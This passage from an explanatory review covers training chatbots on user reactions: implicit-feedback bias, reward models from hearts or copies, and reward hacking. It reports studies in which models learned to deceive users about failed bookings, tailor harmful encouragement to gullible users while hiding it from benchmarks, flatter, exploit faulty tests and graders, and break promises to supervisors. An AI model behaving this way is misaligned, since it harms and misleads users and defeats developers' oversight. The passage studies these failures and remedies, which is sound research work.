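DRIFT did best on WildBench, whose prompts come from the same source as DRIFT's training data. On AlpacaEval, both models did worse after DRIFT than they had with the starting pairs alone. With all 11,000 examples of dissatisfaction, DRIFT's AlpacaEval scores rose to 42.7 and 44.9, about the same as with the starting pairs alone. The paper's main reported gains on AlpacaEval, of up to 12 points, are in win rates that haven't been corrected for length.

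Another possible explanation for DRIFT's success is that Qwen2.5 writes better responses than the 2023 versions of GPT used in WildChat. DRIFT trains the policy to prefer its own responses to the old ones, and SPIN does the reverse. If the policy's own responses are usually better, DRIFT should help and SPIN should do harm, whatever users said about the old responses. Comparing DRIFT with a version that rejects old responses nobody complained about would show how much the complaints contribute.

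### Silence is not disapproval

Apps also record behaviour such as copying a response. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a note to their landlord, another 1,000 ask for advice on dealing with theirs, and 80% of each group like the response. The first group would probably copy more responses, because people copy a note to send it but have little reason to copy advice.

| | Note | Advice |
|---|---|---|
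| People who like the response | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied people who copy it | 60% | 5% |
| All people who copy it | 48% | 4% |
| People who like it, among those who don't copy it | 62% | 79% |

If a developer treats every uncopied response as bad, most of the "bad" labels will be wrong, because most of the people who copied nothing were satisfied. The errors are also uneven, which makes notes seem 12 times as good as advice. A note that only 40% of people liked would get more copies than advice that everyone liked. Statisticians call this uneven recording *selection bias*. WildReward avoids the first problem by discarding neutral messages, but it can still have selection bias, because some kinds of response attract more comments than others.

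Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction for both problems, called ImplicitRM. Let $p$ be the probability that a user likes a response and $a$ the probability that a user who likes it copies it. The chance of a copy is $pa$. If there is no copy, the probability that the user liked the response anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{1-pa}$$

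This is 62% for the note and 79% for the advice, as in the table. ImplicitRM counts a copied response as fully liked and gives an uncopied one a partial label, so each uncopied note counts as 62% liked and 38% disliked. Averaged over all 1,000 people, the labels for both the note and the advice come to 80% liked, which is the true rate.

A developer knows neither $p$ nor $a$, so ImplicitRM trains one small network to estimate each, uses the estimates to calculate the partial labels, trains both networks on those labels, and repeats. The paper proves that the resulting objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but estimating them correctly is the hardest part. The developer can estimate only the product $pa$ from the copy records. A copy rate of 48% could mean that 80% of people like a note and 60% of those copy it, or that 60% like it and 80% of those copy it. The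 formulas treat the two networks alike, so swapping their outputs would fit the data equally well. The developer needs other evidence to tell which is right, such as people's direct answers in a small survey.

The method also assumes that people copy a response only when they approve of it. The paper acknowledges that people misclick, but they may also copy a bad response to fix it or to show a friend how bad it is.

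Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated behaviour. They took datasets with known ratings, turned the ratings into likes and dislikes, and hid most of them according to made-up reaction rates. On a safety dataset, the reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% when the researchers treated silence as disapproval and 75% with the best rival correction. Removing either half of the method lowered the figure, to 68% when the method assumed that no silent user was satisfied and to 65% without the network that learns how reaction rates vary. These results show that the correction can work when simulated users follow its assumptions, but only a test on real users would show how often real users follow them.

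### Mouse movements and gaze

A reader's behaviour may indicate which response they prefer even when they never click. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers as they questioned chatbots, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. The workers compared two responses side by side 695 times. They tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read further into it.

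Reward models given only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, since all the responses came from capable models. A model that used mouse and gaze measurements was right 64% of the time. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the test cases. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%.

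The team then used each set of predictions to train eight small language models with a form of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored responses out of ten, and the table shows the average gain over the same models before this training. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05.

| Source of the preferences | Gain |
|---|---|
| The workers' stated choices | 0.11 |
| Text only | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 0.11 |
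| Mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 0.35 |

Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, perhaps because webcam tracking is imprecise and people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long response. Surprisingly, predictions of the workers' choices worked better than the choices themselves. The researchers attribute this to the degree of confidence that came with the predictions, which their loss could use, whereas the stated choices needed a different loss. The comparison therefore doesn't show that watching people is better than asking them.

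The method also needs people's stated choices at the start, to learn what the movements mean. It can't score a response until somebody has read it, so a developer can't run it on thousands of new responses like an ordinary reward model. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without consent.

### What companies report

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of training a chatbot in public use on its users' reactions. People can attach a heart to a response from Meta AI, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, counting every response without one as a negative example, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

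In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate at which people gave them by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The larger gain takes the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. But scores from the helpfulness reward model, which Meta trained on expert comparisons, fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one, so whether the model improved depends on which measure one trusts.

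Hearts also show selection bias. People gave them mostly in emotional conversations, for recommendations and personal writing, and often to say goodbye. The reward model gave higher scores to a warm tone and lower scores to valid refusals, and it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. Filtering the data barely reduced the penalty on refusals, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

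Code editors get much more complete feedback, because a programmer has to do something with each suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training the autocomplete model in the Cursor editor on whether people accept its suggestions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

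$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these figures imply about as many accepted suggestions as before, with a fifth fewer interruptions. This is probably the clearest success for user reactions, and it comes from a setting with few of the problems of chat. Almost every suggestion gets a verdict within seconds, from the person who needed the code.

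The gains were smaller for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.3% more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%. The new version was also 10% faster, which may itself have pleased users. Missing feedback caused trouble here too, because the team had been discarding cases in which Composer issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail, since doing so avoided a penalty. The team fixed this by counting those cases as failures.

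Even a complete record of which suggestions users accept can mislead. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing on the acceptance rate of its Copilot assistant could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "often useful" as a reward, but the company withdrew the update that introduced them as a reward because it had made ChatGPT too eager to please.

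### Learning from reactions night after night

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so mistakes in interpreting users' reactions could build up over many rounds. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this risk with small Qwen3 models and simulated users. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the user. The study includes 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

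The main danger came from users who stayed polite when the model failed them. An early version of the system that read reactions, trained mostly on WildReward's dataset, classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise with more than 90% confidence. A later version, trained on more varied reactions, still mistook politely giving up for success on a simulated shopping site. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training.

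The final version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed similarly to models trained on the true outcomes. Although few failures had slipped into their training data, they then fell behind, apparently because so few reactions were clear enough to use. By day 60, they were no better than models that judged their own work.

Kongsilp also tested the system on customer service tasks, where the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's records. The system interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures, because the customers had thanked the agent when they couldn't see that it had not done what they asked.

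## When does feedback that a method accepts make behaviour worse?

The simulated customers who thanked the agent were being honest, but a model that learns well from their thanks learns to look successful. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the reward rises during training while the behaviour the developer wanted gets worse.

Some failures have other causes. The loss can be flawed, as when DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely. The label can be bad because someone recognised flattery and approved of it anyway. Or the person may lack the knowledge to judge, as those customers did. A better loss would help in the DPO case, but in the other two the model would only learn flattery or concealment faster.

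### Training on thumbs-ups from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to repeatedly train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the model talked to other language models that played users and rated its responses. KTO then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and the updated model started the next round.

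There were four settings, in which harmful or dishonest responses could earn better ratings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
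| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The starting model did almost none of this, apart from political flattery and some of the harmful advice. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the therapy chats, users could read everything relevant, so the problem was what they approved of. In the booking chats, they couldn't see the tool's error message, so even a sensible user might have thanked the model without knowing it had lied.

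At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The others had independent-minded profiles and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave properly with everyone else. The result also held without explicit hints of gullibility.

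Feedback from the other 98% of users can outweigh this group's feedback only when the model has to give everyone the same response. If the model can tell from the prompt which kind of user is asking, it earns the highest reward by giving each group the response that group prefers.

### Tests, filters and safety data

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. On public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of therapy users were gameable, there was no difference. Benchmark prompts don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a developer would have to examine responses to prompts like those used in training to find it.

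Williams and colleagues added established safety data to every round of KTO. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats. The safety data did improve the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

The team also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale, and in another version they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter detected this less reliably. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations,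 but the model still learned the harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed.

### Would another method have avoided this?

Williams and colleagues expect the same from other methods, because the problem comes from optimising for imperfect feedback, which is not specific to KTO. In preliminary experiments, they got similar results with a variant of expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own most successful responses. They also expect stronger optimisers to make manipulation more effective.

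Suppose the reference model lies about a failed booking once in 1,000 conversations, and lying earns 1 point more reward than admitting the failure. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of lying by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, lies rise from 0.1% of responses to about 96%. With $\beta = 1$, they rise only to 0.27%, but the stronger penalty would limit a useful improvement just as much. Methods may differ in how quickly they reach this optimum, but any method that reaches it will produce lies at the same rate.

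The experiments did not involve real users, because repeated deployment would have been expensive and ethically difficult. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful-advice setting was unrealistic, but they found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

There is some evidence that real users also reward responses that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to analyse more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It flagged those that might distort someone's beliefs or lead them to leave moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude. Flagged conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average. This correlation doesn't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Severe cases were rare, with the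 most common kind appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. But some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, which an immediate thumbs-up can't reflect.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem. It gives no results for a version without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

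The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training, so they were a poor check on whether that feedback was misleading. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

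OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt two days later, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, introduce an optional early trial, and let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials go well. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that future training would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

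Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure, and continued use is a doubtful substitute. Han and colleagues chose hearts as the reward for Meta AI partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Yet strong optimisation for hearts could produce repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People may keep returning to a chatbot that pleases them even if it has become less useful.

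### Are pairwise preferences safer?

Pairwise comparisons have also produced flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight bias in comparisons can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a user states a false belief, and labellers prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement then has a reward advantage of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, optimising that reward multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4. A model that agreed 20% of the time before this optimisation would agree 65% of the time after it.

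More generally, let $p$ be the share of the reference model's responses that agree with the false belief. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and correcting responses. In the notation used earlier, their result is

$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(\text{agree}) - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

The change in agreement is largest when the reference model's responses are split between agreeing and correcting, and close to zero when nearly all are of one kind. Because the averages are taken over exponentiated rewards, a few flattering responses with very high rewards can increase agreement even if correcting responses have a higher average reward.

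Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

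Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when people judge answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception in the prompt. If they are right, thumbs-ups from users are riskier than comparisons by independent labellers because of who gives the feedback rather than its format. Williams and colleagues make the related point that a model usually has no information about a hired labeller, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person.

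Studies that directly compare feedback formats have mostly used AI judges, which seem easier to manipulate when they compare pairs of responses than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses that a judge had ranked lower to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing the facts. The judge then changed its preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each response separately.

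Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on responses that broke formatting instructions, which a program could check. Making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise judgements but barely affected separate scores. This suggests that coarse scoring doesn't fully explain why separate scores are more stable. Coarseness was a possible explanation because the judges gave responses of equal quality identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. The study covered four open models and didn't train a policy on their judgements.

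In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model to judge its solutions. They used an answer key only to measure progress. The model eventually learned to win approval for wrong answers when the judge assessed solutions one at a time, and it learned to do so faster when the judge picked the better of two. It learned the judge's preferences more efficiently from pairs, but those preferences depended on more than correctness. The pairwise experiment was preliminary and did not use a separate set of test problems.

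Labels made by a program can fail just as badly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model against a faulty test. The share of responses that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model often exploited the fault even before training, when 56% of its passing responses were wrong. GRPO gave all passing responses the same reward, whether or not they were correct.

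### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn the wrong goal from labels that are all correct. If a grader always rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the developer's wishes and a model that tries to please the grader will behave identically, so the labels can't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader.

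Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, a grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders want honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows the leaders' preferences, and the second should be more honest if it follows the grader's.

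The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
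|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader more on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

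To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding choice, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted much less.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend varied between tasks. The documents may also have had other effects, because both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before. The released o3 had further training, so these figures don't describe its behaviour. But they show why collecting more labels of the same kind may not help. A model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets full marks, and penalising its mistakes may teach it what the grader now checks.

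### Remedies for biased labels and limited knowledge

Asking more people for feedback helps when their mistakes are unrelated, because unrelated mistakes partly cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who label data under the same conditions may share a bias. Their agreement would then look like a sign of quality, and checks that discard unusual answers wouldn't remove the bias.

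A known bias can be easier to correct. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. For each prompt, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left(0,\; \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the 55% example this comes to 0.2, which exactly cancels the reward advantage. They prove that, among policies that don't increase agreement, the corrected policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would produce. They did not train a model this way, but cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several responses. To apply the correction, the developer needs to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. A policy might also learn to agree in ways the detector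 misses.

Balancing a flawed signal against other rewards limits the harm it can do but does not make it more accurate. Han and colleagues balanced hearts this way, yet safety scores still fell, and the drop was similar with the small weight on hearts and the larger one.

When the judge lacks knowledge, a critic may be able to supply it. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve problems and to argue that its solutions were wrong. A weaker judge read both sides, and the critic lost whatever reward the solver gained. Without the critic, the judge got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones during training, and the solver's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, and so wouldn't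 know when to stop training.

Peak accuracy rose less, from 72.6% to 74.7%. It reached 77.3% when an answer key provided the rewards. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. Its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they can keep a critic from explaining a complicated error.

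The critic in these experiments could find mistakes by reading the solution. To expose a false claim about a booking, it would need the booking tool's records. A developer who can give the critic those records could also show them to the user, or have a program check them before the thumbs-up counts as feedback.
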